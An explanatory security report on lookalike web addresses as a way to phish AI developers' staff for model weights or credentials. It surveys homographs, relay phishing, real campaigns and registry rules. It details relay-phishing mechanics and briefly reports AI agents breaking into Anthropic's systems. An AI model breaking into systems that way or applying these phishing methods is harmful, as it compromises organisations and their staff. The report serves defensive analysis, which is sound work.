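# Lookalike web addresses as a way to steal model weights or API credentials from AI developers' staff

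## What lookalike addresses are and what they could be used to steal

A lookalike domain is a domain name chosen to be mistaken for another. It can contain a misspelling, an added word, or a character from another alphabet that looks like a Latin letter. The usual danger is phishing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* defines phishing as an attack that lures a person to a counterfeit login service and tricks them into revealing information that the attacker can use to pose as them at the real one.

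Companies that train the most capable AI models have two things that an attacker using a lookalike address might want. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An API credential is a secret string or token that lets a program use a service as the credential's owner. Staff at these companies log in through web pages, and a convincing fake of one of those pages might give an outsider a way in. How far the outsider would get depends on the address, the login and the systems behind it.

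### How to read a web address

The parts of a web address, or URL, come in a fixed order. In `https://login.example.com/reset?user=anna#top`, the scheme (`https`) sets how the browser fetches the page, and the host (`login.example.com`) determines which site the browser contacts. The path (`/reset`), the query (`?user=anna`) and the fragment (`#top`) come next and have meaning only within that site.

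Only the end of the host identifies the site, so a reader has to start from the right. The ending `com` is a public suffix, an ending under which the public can register names. The suffix and the one label before it form the registrable domain, here `example.com`. Some suffixes have two labels, which is why the BBC's registrable domain in Britain is `bbc.co.uk`. Whoever holds the registrable domain can put any words in front of it or after the slash. The address `https://example.com.help.example.net/example.com/login` contains `example.com` twice but belongs to the holder of `example.net`.

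Browsers look up domain endings in a shared file, the Public Suffix List, which also includes some hosting services. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browser makers follow, treats `github.io` as a suffix, so each customer's name under it is a separate site. WHATWG also warns that copies of the list differ between programs, and it advises against treating the registrable domain as a hard security boundary.

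The domain name is still the best clue a person has to who runs a website. *Cutting through the Confusion* (Holgers, Watson and Gribble, 2006) calls it the first and most important indication of who is at the other end of a link. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, say that the address bar is often the only security information users see directly. The `https` at the start of an address protects the connection to that domain, but it doesn't show that the site is genuine, because a fake site can have an encrypted connection to its own domain.

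### Names in other alphabets

The domain name system, the directory that turns names into network addresses, works with basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens, which excludes most of the world's writing systems. An internationalised domain name (IDN) contains characters outside that set. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1996 proposal and cites an industry estimate that registered IDNs grew from 2.0 million in 2009 to 7.5 million in December 2017.

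IDNs work without any change to the underlying directory because the browser first translates them using a plain-letter encoding called Punycode. Each encoded label starts with `xn--`. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives the example of `öbb.at`, the name of the Austrian railways, which becomes `xn--bb-eka.at`. The letters `bb` stay as they are, and `eka` encodes the `ö` and its position. People see `öbb.at`, while the directory receives only the encoded form.

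Some characters in different alphabets look the same. The standard example is the small letter a, whose Latin and Cyrillic versions look identical in most fonts but are unrelated characters to a computer. A homograph domain is a lookalike domain that exploits this. It can look identical to the real name on the screen but belong to a different owner, and only its Punycode form shows the difference. Browsers therefore show some IDNs in Punycode, and Chrome decides which ones by running a list of checks on each label.

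The idea is older than the wide use of IDNs. *The Homograph Attack*, published by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher in February 2002, starts with a hoax from April 2000. An anonymous author posted a false takeover story about the company PairGain on a page that imitated the Bloomberg news service. PairGain's shares rose 31 percent and then fell sharply. Readers believed the page even though its address was just a string of numbers. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher argued that names in national alphabets would let a forger do much better, since even a careful reader could not tell the fake address from the real one.

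They demonstrated this by registering a version of `microsoft.com` that contained Russian letters. On a companion page with the same title, Gabrilovich states that they bought the name legally from an ordinary registrar, only to show that it could be done. However, most browsers of the time needed an extra program to open such a name, and some would have shown it in encoded form.

Browsers caught up within a few years, but their makers disagreed on what to do. According to a February 2005 advisory on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Opera believed it had implemented IDNs correctly and planned no changes, while Mozilla told users how to turn IDNs off and looked for a longer-term solution. Malwarebytes' *Out of character* (2017) describes how the problem returned to the news in April 2017, when security enthusiast Xudong Zheng showed that several browsers did not flag a name written wholly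 in one foreign alphabet.

In *IDNs and Phishing* (2017), the internet industry association eco called homograph phishing rare and not new. The association had an interest in saying so, because it was urging people not to disable IDNs, but its judgement is consistent with how few famous cases the technique had produced in fifteen years of being public. Two years later, Suzuki and colleagues were more worried, citing the growth in registrations and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which reported in May 2018 that attackers had imitated its main domain with a homograph. Binance resembles an AI developer in that one login there was worth a great deal.

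### Three tricks that people confuse

Writers often use one word for several lookalike tricks. Chromium's guidelines on URL display, for instance, also use "homograph" when a digit replaces a similar letter. It helps to distinguish the tricks because a defence against one may do nothing against another.

A homograph domain depends on characters from another alphabet, so registries can stop it by applying rules about alphabets when they sell domains, and browsers can do the same when they display them.

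A plain-letter lookalike uses only ordinary letters, digits and hyphens. If a company's real site were `acme.example`, then `acme-login.example` would be a plain-letter lookalike. The browser has no Punycode form to fall back on, so it displays the name exactly as it is. Chromium's display guidelines don't cover such names. Its engineers note that the web's security model expects users to know which names belong to real organisations, which is hard for anyone whose employer uses dozens of outside services.

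A disguised link, or cloaked URL, hides where it leads and need not involve a lookalike domain. In the simplest case, the link text in an email shows one address and the link opens another. A subtler kind uses an old feature of the address format that allows a user name before the host, separated by an @ sign. Berners-Lee (2005) warned in *URI Generic Syntax* that a forger could put a trusted name in that position, and pointed out that the trick exploits what people expect an address to mean, not a flaw in the software. The deception usually ends when the page has loaded and the address bar shows the true host, whereas a good homograph or plain-letter lookalike still deceives there.

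In cloaking, the attacker's server shows the phishing page to the intended victim and a harmless page to security scanners. Despite the similar name, a cloaked URL is something different. An attacker can combine cloaking with any of the three.

### What a fake login page can take

A password works repeatedly for anyone who knows it until somebody changes it. A one-time code, from a text message or an app, proves that the user has a particular phone or other device and works only once. Many people assume that the code makes a stolen password useless.

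Verification codes sent by text message expire quickly, so they protect an account only if the thief is slow, and a program can use one within a second. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) lists 425 of these codes alongside 509 pairs of user names and passwords in data leaked from phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake login pages. People evidently type their codes into fake pages as well as their passwords.

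Relay phishing, also called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, automates that step. The fake page passes whatever the victim types to the real site, passes the real site's replies back, and keeps the resulting session. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher imagined most of this in 2002, with a forged bank address and a hidden proxy that forwarded all traffic to the real bank. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026), a study of password protocols, explains that extra login steps fail here because the victim is trying to log in and will gladly help. They will supply the code and tap "approve" on a phone prompt.

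The attacker ends up with the session cookie, a token that the site leaves in the browser after login so that people don't have to log in again on every page. It works as proof of login until it expires. NIST requires that the continuity of a session rest on possession of such a secret, and an ordinary cookie requires nothing more than possession, so a copy in another browser works as well as the original. The attacker may need the copy only long enough to register a login device of their own. *LEGION* (2026), a security benchmark that tests AI agents on investigating simulated break-ins, has a relay-phishing scenario in which the intruder does this after replaying the stolen session.

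A hardware security key is a small device that signs a login challenge, a fresh random value from the site. It uses a separate secret for each site and never uses one site's secret to sign a login to another. A passkey uses the same protocol and can be stored on a phone or laptop. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* does not count codes that a person types by hand as phishing-resistant, because an impostor can relay them. It does count keys that follow the WebAuthn standard, because they tie the secret to the site's domain name. A homograph domain may look identical to the real one, but it is a different string of characters, so the key has no secret for it. NIST requires a phishing-resistant method to protect the user "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person who logs in.

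### What is at stake, and whose credentials

Weights and API credentials differ most obviously in size. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Weights are kept on guarded servers, and few employees have a reason to download them. An API credential is usually a line or two of text that fits in a chat message, and it can be used from any machine unless its issuer has restricted it to certain ones. A thief can therefore take a credential in a moment, but stealing weights requires an account with access to them, a way to copy them out, and hours of uninterrupted transfer.

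News reports tend to mix up two kinds of API credentials. Customers of an AI developer receive API keys that let their programs call its models. A thief who steals one can run up the customer's bill and use the models under the customer's name, but gets no closer to the weights. Staff hold internal credentials, such as logins to the company's cloud accounts, tokens for its code repositories, and keys for the services that train and run its models. This report focuses on staff credentials because they open systems that customers can't access.

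One phished login may also open mail, documents and code at once, because many companies use single sign-on, in which one account gives access to many applications. An intruder can then use that access to find more credentials. *LEGION* includes scenarios in which an intruder uses a developer's login to copy private code repositories and search them for embedded secrets, or reads API keys from a company's key vault. These scenarios are exercises, not real incidents, but they show which attacks defenders think are worth rehearsing.

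### The five steps of an attempt

An attempt to get from a lookalike domain to keys or weights has to pass five steps.

1. Somebody registers the name. A registrar, the shop that sells domain names, must accept the order, and the registry, which operates an ending such as .com, must permit the characters.
2. The browser shows the name deceptively. For a homograph domain this means the foreign letters and not the Punycode form. A plain-letter lookalike passes automatically.
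3. The person and the scanners accept it. Mail filters and link scanners have to let the message through, and the reader has to believe the page.
4. The login yields something usable, such as a password that works alone or a live session cookie.
5. The account reaches keys or weights, directly or by way of other systems.

If each step has some chance of success given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of the whole is the product of the five:

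$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

One factor near zero is enough to defeat the attempt. But an attacker can send the same link to many people, which weakens any defense that depends on human attention. If, for illustration, each of 200 employees independently has a 2 percent chance of believing the page, the chance that at least one of them believes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Sending more links helps much less against a defense that works the same way every time, such as a security key's check of the domain name, provided that every account requires the key and offers no weaker way to log in.

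## Known phishing against AI developers' staff and software engineers

Few phishing attempts against AI developers' staff are publicly known, and the best-documented one did not use a fake login page. Lookalike domains are more common in attacks on people connected to the developers, such as policy experts who correspond with them and programmers whose code they install.

### Malware for OpenAI's employees

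In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed several OpenAI employees to ask for help with a problem. The attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a Windows shortcut. Opening it would have displayed a document full of what looked like ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st RAT, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the attackers could then have run commands, taken screenshots and stolen data.

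OpenAI suspects that SweetSpecter, the group behind the emails, is based in China. The group had previously targeted political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside source whose security team had seen them. OpenAI's own security team then contacted the employees who seemed to be targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts.

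The group had also emailed some employees' personal addresses. OpenAI's finding concerned corporate addresses, and a company's mail controls don't cover private mailboxes. An employee who opened the file at home would have had only the mail provider's filter and their own suspicion for protection.

Proofpoint, an email security company, had reported the same campaign months earlier. Its *Security Brief* describes an attachment with the same name and fewer than ten recipients, all directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* covered the finding that May and called such a narrow campaign rare, but nobody named the organisation until OpenAI identified itself in October (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

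Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the method technically sophisticated. The sender used a free email account and asked to be connected to "technical personnel". Across the group's campaigns, almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be public already. Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to obtain non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

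SweetSpecter owned a domain that imitated Google Drive. It was an earlier address of the server that the group's malware contacted for instructions, so no employee had to be fooled by it. Such a name may look harmless to anyone reviewing network logs. By May 2024 the group had moved to a different domain.

The emails had to pass only two of the five steps in a lookalike attempt, getting past the mail controls and persuading somebody to open a file. The other three, registering a deceptive name, its display in the browser and the login, did not apply. If the attack had worked, a hardware security key would have helped little, because the intruders would have controlled a computer on which the employee was already logged in.

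The attackers also used ChatGPT. OpenAI found a cluster of accounts on the same infrastructure. Their users had asked for attachment names that would avoid blocking and for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its models had given the group nothing it couldn't have found in public sources.

### Hijacked social media accounts

Attackers have repeatedly taken over X (formerly Twitter) accounts belonging to OpenAI or its staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024) describes four cases. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, briefly lost control of her account in June 2023, and a hijacker took over chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in June 2024. On 22 September 2024, researcher Jason Wei's account advertised a fake OpenAI cryptocurrency token. A similar post appeared on the company's press account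 the next evening, and some users could still see it about an hour later.

That Monday morning, hours before the press account was taken over, a member of OpenAI's security staff had sent employees a memo about a rise in account takeovers, with a guide to securing their accounts. So the company had noticed that the problem was not limited to the accounts of well-known people.

In late 2024, Anthropic's compromised X account displayed a token address for about 30 minutes before the company regained control, according to Vasileva's *Anthropic X account was compromised to promote a crypto AI agent*. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, compared the incident to the hijacking of OpenAI's account earlier that year.

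Bloomberg did not report how the hijackers got into the OpenAI accounts, so these takeovers may not have involved phishing of staff. SecurityWeek covered a wave of similar takeovers whose victims included the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the security firm Mandiant, where the attackers had guessed a password. The only fake site in the OpenAI case was used after the takeover, and it targeted the public. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI's Newsroom X account breached by crypto scammers* (2024) describes a link in the post to a page that imitated OpenAI's website and asked visitors to connect their cryptocurrency accounts.

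A hijacked X account gives no access to keys or weights, but it is useful for a second attack, because a direct message from a chief scientist's real account is more convincing than a message from a lookalike domain. The hijackers in these cases seem to have wanted only quick money.

Anthropic confirmed a more serious intrusion in October 2026. The Russian journalist Монахова reported in *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic* that AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup, got into part of Anthropic's corporate systems and reached internal data, but not users' conversations with Claude or the models' source code. This would count as a phishing case only if the agents turned out to have got in through phishing.

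### Policy experts and a fake Anthropic employee

Relay phishing has moved closer to AI developers by targeting people who study and regulate them. The first public report on a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China appeared on 1 October 2026. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the group posing as well-known people in economics and AI. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), the group had targeted staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025.

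In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The military's use of Anthropic's models was being publicly debated at the time, so an analyst might well have expected such a request.

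From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Its messages invited targets to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls.

The opening emails contained no malicious link, so a scanner had nothing to examine. Only people who replied received one. Markovic describes what happened next:

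1. The target clicked a shortened link, which concealed its destination.
2. The link led to a domain under the group's control, where a fake loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, concealed an automated check of the visitor.
3. A second domain showed what looked like a OneDrive folder of relevant documents.
4. A click on a document opened an imitation of a Chrome login window, drawn inside the page.
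5. The kit relayed whatever the target typed to Microsoft, submitted one-time codes as soon as they validated, accepted the "Keep me signed in" prompt and captured the session cookies.

Microsoft's servers would have received a correct password and a correct code. The login would also have passed conditional access checks, which enforce a company's restrictions on logins. Mascellino notes that the "Keep me signed in" step makes the stolen session last longer.

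The group's domains usually had names that suggested file sharing or cloud services. Among the few that imitated particular organisations, two misspelled the name of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, and one was modelled on the Japan–Taiwan Exchange Association. All of these used ordinary letters. The July campaigns depended little on the domain name to deceive people, because the shortened link hid it before the click and the imitation window distracted from it afterwards.

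At least one target, Alex Engler, checked with others in the field and realised that the invitation in Parker's name came from an impostor. Engler, a former White House official who heads a centre on technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that it had felt "slightly, nebulously off". AsiaOne carried the Reuters story as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Parker knew of two people who had received such messages. It is not publicly known whether anyone lost an account.

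Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, about as many as SweetSpecter had. The earlier example assumed 200 employees, each with a 2 percent chance of believing a page. With ten targets at 2 percent, the chance that at least one believes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If a well-researched approach from a respected colleague raises each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance that at least one believes it rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but they explain why a group might spend weeks on an invented committee instead of sending more emails.

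In Proofpoint's view, the campaign showed "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". It attributed the campaign to China based on the malware, the infrastructure and the choice of targets. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

None of the known targets worked for an AI developer, but developers' policy staff write to the same experts, and an intruder in a think tank's mailbox could continue a real conversation with those staff from a real address. Proofpoint advised organisations to adopt passkeys, because a passkey for a Microsoft account won't work on a domain that isn't Microsoft's. It recommended that individuals check unexpected approaches through a separate channel, as Engler had done.

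### A supplier's staff: Mixpanel

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to track how visitors used its website for API customers. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. A day later it knew that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

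The dataset could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says it did not include passwords, API keys, payment details, session tokens or chat content. OpenAI said the attacker had not entered its systems. In December it clarified that the incident also affected some ChatGPT users who had logged in to the API site or submitted help-centre tickets.

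Mixpanel hasn't published the address in the text messages, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a lookalike domain. The company revoked all active sessions and reset every employee's password, which would make sense after relay phishing but also after any stolen login. Twilio's *Incident Report* describes a 2022 breach of the communications company that also began with text messages to staff.

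The stolen data was useful to a thief seeking API credentials because it listed people who hold them. An email that correctly gives a customer's name and account identifier is more believable than a generic one. OpenAI warned customers to expect such messages and reminded them that it doesn't ask for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

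### Package maintainers and other engineers

The attacks that most resemble the lookalike login page scenario hit programmers who maintain open-source software. Much of that software comes from two public registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python, the main language of machine learning. An attacker who gets into a maintainer's account can release new versions of their packages, which other people's computers may then install automatically.

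In July 2025 attackers sent npm maintainers emails forged to look as if they came from the registry's real support address. The emails linked to a copy of the npm website on a domain that differed from the real one by one letter. The attack deceived the maintainer of eslint-config-prettier, a tool with tens of millions of downloads a week, and the attackers used the stolen credential to release versions containing Windows malware.

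PyPI's administrators warned of a similar campaign against Python programmers later that month. The attackers asked recipients to verify their email addresses, again using a domain with one letter changed. Their page passed each login through to the real PyPI, so a victim might not notice anything unusual. Malicious releases of the num2words package followed.

The most damaging email went out on 8 September 2025. The sender's domain had npm's name spelt correctly but a different ending. The attackers told maintainers that their two-factor login was out of date and that npm would soon lock their accounts. Josh Junon, who maintains several small but very popular tools, entered his password and a one-time code. The attackers then released malicious versions of at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. That month, PyPI users also received another round of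 emails from a new lookalike domain.

Other programmers spotted the September code quickly, and the bad versions stayed available for only a few hours. The code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments in web browsers, and the thieves earned very little. If they had written it to search developers' machines for API credentials, it could have done far more damage in the same few hours. A poisoned package can reach an AI developer's employees who never saw a phishing email, since they only have to install it.

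These cases show that the first four steps can all succeed against experienced programmers, even when the lookalike address differs from the real one only by a changed letter or a different ending. The last step was also easy, because npm allowed one logged-in maintainer to publish without anyone else's approval. GitHub, which owns npm, later announced that it would phase out typed one-time codes in favour of logins that use the same protocol as hardware security keys.

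*The Idiot Files* (Coyier, 2026) describes a November 2026 case that involved no lookalike domain. Someone posing as an OpenAI manager congratulated Coyier on a new AI feature of CodePen, the coding site he works on, and proposed a meeting. The X account was verified, with a good number of followers and a matching LinkedIn profile. X showed a notice that the username had changed recently, which Coyier noticed but discounted.

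Coyier checked the address of the booking link, and it was a genuine link to Calendly, a widely used scheduling service. After he picked a time, the site sent him back to X to approve an app that asked for permission to post for him. He approved it, assuming it was an AI tool the manager had built to keep track of contacts. The attackers then posted from his account until friends alerted him and he revoked the app's access.

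He read the address correctly, but that did not protect him. A security key would not have stopped the attack either, because he was already logged in to the genuine X and gave the permission himself. The same trick could work wherever an employee can authorise an outside app to use a work account.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as bait

Much of the 2026 news about phishing and AI companies is about impersonation of the companies rather than attacks on their staff. According to *Be careful where you click* (Hale, 2026), ChatGPT had joined Microsoft and Google among the most-impersonated brands online by July. That ranking reflects how many people have ChatGPT accounts and does not measure the danger to OpenAI's employees.

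*A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a typical example from September. Recipients got a fake ChatGPT bill for $23.80 with a Google link that hid its real destination, a copy of OpenAI's login page. The attackers wanted customers' passwords, not staff logins.

In a June campaign, attackers created ChatGPT workspaces, the shared accounts that companies set up for their staff, and named them after real companies. They then invited those companies' employees through OpenAI's own invitation system, so they needed no fake page. The security firm Push Security noticed the scheme. Antipov (2026) explained in *Вам письмо от OpenAI!* (Russian for "You have a letter from OpenAI!") that the invitations were hard to catch because they came from a legitimate OpenAI address, passed the checks that mail systems run on senders, and looked like any other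 invitation. An employee who accepted could end up typing company secrets into the attacker's workspace.

After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI advised checking that a message comes from an official OpenAI domain. That check could have helped against the false bill, but the workspace invitations would have passed it.

Phishing groups also use AI companies' products to write their messages, again mostly to target people who are neither AI developers' staff nor software engineers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wanted short, polite emails in several languages, written as if by academics or conference organisers. OpenAI linked the accounts to groups that had targeted Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks. The users fixed tone and regional vocabulary but left in giveaways such as implausible contact details. They also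 looked into generating lists of targets automatically from web pages, though OpenAI could not confirm that they did so. If that becomes routine, phishing groups will be able to research hundreds of people as carefully as TA419 researched fewer than ten.

### Which kinds of address the attackers used

| Kind of address | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No link, malware attached | OpenAI employees, May 2024 | Controls kept the emails out of corporate inboxes |
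| Plain-letter lookalike | npm and PyPI maintainers, July and September 2025 | Some maintainers logged in, and attackers released malicious packages |
| Plain-letter lookalike behind a shortened link | AI policy experts (TA419), July 2026 | One known target checked with colleagues; other outcomes not public |
| Genuine domain of a trusted service | Coyier, November 2026 | He approved an app, and attackers posted as him |
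| Genuine OpenAI email | Staff of various companies, June 2026 | Invitations passed the mail checks |
| Google link to a copied login page | ChatGPT customers, September 2026 | Number of victims not public |
| Address not public | Mixpanel employees, November 2025 | Attacker exported data on OpenAI's customers |
| Way in not public | X accounts of OpenAI, its staff and Anthropic, 2023–2024 | Fake token advertisements |

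The table contains no homograph domain. The lookalikes whose spelling is public use only ordinary letters. The nearest comparison is the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which reported a homograph of its main domain in 2018.

Attackers have little reason to go to the extra trouble of using homographs, since a browser may expose them and plain-letter lookalikes were good enough to fool package maintainers. But only five of the campaigns above used lookalike domains whose spelling is public (TA419's and the four against maintainers), and none of those were homographs. Even if three in ten such campaigns used homographs, there would be about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of finding none in five. The five also aren't fully independent, since the attacks on npm and PyPI closely resemble each other. They are good evidence that homographs are not the usual method, but weak evidence that nobody uses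 them.

AI companies' silence about phishing of their staff is weaker evidence that it is rare than it might seem. Breach laws in many countries require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, which makes a case like Mixpanel's hard to conceal. An email stopped by a filter, or a staff login reset within the hour, generally creates no such duty. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic (2026) presented only "some" of its cases when it reported on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and attacks on a company's own staff are more embarrassing to describe than misuse by outsiders.

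The known cases became public months after they happened. OpenAI confirmed SweetSpecter's emails five months after they were sent. TA419's use of an Anthropic employee's name became public after nearly eight months, and the group had been active for about a year and a half before anyone publicly described it. Attempts from the second half of 2026 may not be public yet.

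## What registries and registrars stop, and how many lookalike domains exist

A registrar accepted the order for each lookalike domain in the cases above. A refusal would have ended the attempt before anyone had to judge whether an email or login page was genuine.

The rules on who can buy which domain name depend partly on the name's ending. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system. It has contracts with the registries behind generic endings such as .com and with the registrars that sell names under them. Registries for country-code endings, such as .jp for Japan, set most of their own rules. The .ai ending that many AI companies use is the country code for Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean.

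### Rules before the sale

Under guidelines that ICANN and several large registries published in 2003, a registry lists the characters it accepts in IDNs and refuses all others. Suzuki and colleagues show that these lists differ a great deal. Japan's registry accepts only Japanese characters and the basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so nobody can use accented or Cyrillic letters to imitate a Latin-letter name under .jp. By contrast, the .com list in May 2019 drew on 97 blocks of Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters.

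ICANN's guidelines also ban most mixing of alphabets within one name, except in languages such as Japanese that normally combine several. Verisign, the registry for .com, applies such a ban. The imitation of `microsoft.com` that Gabrilovich and Gontmakher bought in 2002 combined Russian and Latin letters, so Verisign would refuse it today.

Two kinds of homograph get past the ban. The first is written entirely in one non-Latin alphabet, which works only if that alphabet has a lookalike for every letter of the real name. Browsers have added display checks against this kind. The second uses Latin letters but adds an accent or other small mark to one of them. A hurried reader may miss the mark, and a registry has no reason to refuse a name that could be ordinary French or Vietnamese.

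Registries can also treat lookalikes as variants of one name and either block them or sell them only to the holder of the original. EURid, the registry for .eu, is stricter than Verisign. It sells only Latin-letter names under .eu and puts Greek and Cyrillic names under separate endings in those alphabets. Once someone holds a name, EURid blocks any others that count as lookalikes under its tables.

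Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen (2019), in *Funny Accents*, measured how often such rules prevent a purchase. They searched the home page titles of one million popular domains for accented spellings of the words in each domain. For example, a page titled "Nestlé" made `nestlé.com` a candidate lookalike for `nestle.com`. The search produced 15,276 candidates that a visitor could easily mistake for the brand's own address.

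| Status of the 15,276 names in 2018 | Share |
|---|---|
| Free to register at once through a large registrar | 43% |
| Unavailable because the registry blocked similar names or restricted who could buy | 27% |
| Already registered | 21% |
| Barred by the registry's list of characters | 9% |

The character lists did little on their own to stop lookalike domains, and they also blocked legitimate owners. Few registries accept the letter Š, so the carmaker Škoda can't register its correctly spelt name under most domain endings.

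Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, ordered ten homographs of popular sites through GoDaddy, the largest registrar, and all ten orders went through. The sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 74 percent. Even at that rate, refusals would be little obstacle to an attacker, who could choose another name.

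Character rules don't stop lookalikes spelled in plain letters. A registrar selling a name like `acme-login.example` checks that it is free and takes the payment. Whether anyone checks the buyer depends on the domain ending. According to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), a yearly study by an American consulting firm, country-code endings had 14 phishing domains per 10,000 registered names, compared with 29 for .com and .net and 204 for the generic endings introduced since 2014, such as .top and .xyz.

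Interisle attributes much of this gap to verification, since registries that check their customers' details have less abuse. This is a correlation, and price could explain part of it, because phishers also prefer cheap names. Some registries now screen orders automatically. EURid's early-warning system, for example, puts suspicious registrations on hold before the domain starts to work.

Interisle also recommends limits on bulk buying. At least 37 percent of the phishing domains in its data were bought in batches, the largest of which contained 17,591 names bought at one registrar in about ten hours. Such limits would hinder mass phishing but would make no difference to someone who needs only one convincing name to approach ten employees of an AI developer.

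### Complaints after the sale

Anyone who finds a phishing site can report it to the registrar. ICANN's contract used to require registrars only to investigate such reports and respond appropriately. Since amendments took effect on 5 April 2024, a registrar with actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for phishing, malware or a botnet must promptly take steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. Registries have a similar duty, which they can also meet by referring the case to the registrar.

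The contract sets no time limit in hours for "promptly". The duty starts only when a domain is used, so a registrar doesn't have to act on a lookalike that has no website yet, however obvious its purpose. Cloaking also makes evidence harder to gather, because registrar staff who follow up a report may see only the harmless page. The amendments don't cover names under country-code endings, including .ai.

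Enforcement has been slow. In July 2024 ICANN sent a breach notice to the registry for .top, a Chinese company, in part for failing to handle abuse reports. ICANN extended the deadline five times and declared the breach cured in June 2025. Interisle counted 32,124 .top names used in phishing against the US Postal Service alone between May 2024 and April 2025. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) found that registrars and registries had suspended only small percentages of the domains on security blocklists. The criminal organisation FUNNULL kept acquiring domain names after the US government imposed sanctions on it in May 2025.

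A trademark owner can also file a complaint under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which binds everyone who buys a name under a generic ending. The owner must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that its holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can then transfer the name to the owner. The procedure usually takes about two months. A quicker one for the newer generic endings takes a few weeks, but it covers only clear-cut cases and suspends the name instead of transferring it.

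Courts can take even longer. OpenAI's best-known name dispute was with an entrepreneur who used "Open AI" with a space and owned the matching .ai address. The company sued in August 2023 and won a preliminary injunction about six months later, in February 2024. The case was about a rival claim to the name, not phishing, but a delay that long would be a problem for any victim of a fake login page.

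### How many homographs there are

In the first careful count, Holgers, Watson and Gribble recorded the web requests of the University of Washington's computer science department for nine days. They then generated lookalikes of each visited site's address, with up to three characters swapped, and checked which were registered. They found 237, of which 29 were internationalized domain names (IDNs). None of the 828 computers in the trace had visited a lookalike that didn't belong to the real site's owner.

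Most of the lookalikes examined were harmless. About 45 percent showed advertisements, and the few that copied a real site were parodies or warnings about homographs.

Finding no visits in nine days is limited evidence that such visits are rare. The result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 0.36 percent of computers visiting such a site every nine days. If the nine-day periods were independent, the upper limit over a year would be about 14 percent of computers. The people in the trace were mostly computer scientists doing their normal work, and nobody was known to be sending them fake links.

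By 2017 researchers could search whole registries. Liu and colleagues searched 154 million names under .com, .net, .org and 53 endings written in other alphabets, and found about 1.4 million internationalized domain names (IDNs). They used a program to compare an image of each IDN with images of the 1,000 most popular domains. The program matched 1,516 IDNs closely enough to count as homographs, and 91 of these looked identical to the real name. Of the 1,516, only 100 were on a blocklist, and the brands themselves owned at least 73.

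The researchers opened a sample of 100 homographs and found mostly empty or unused sites, with one clear attack on customers of the Chinese payment service Alipay. They also looked for signs that people reach homographs through typing mistakes, the way they reach ordinary misspellings, and found very few. Hardly anyone types a foreign letter by accident, so an attacker who buys a homograph still has to get a link to the victim.

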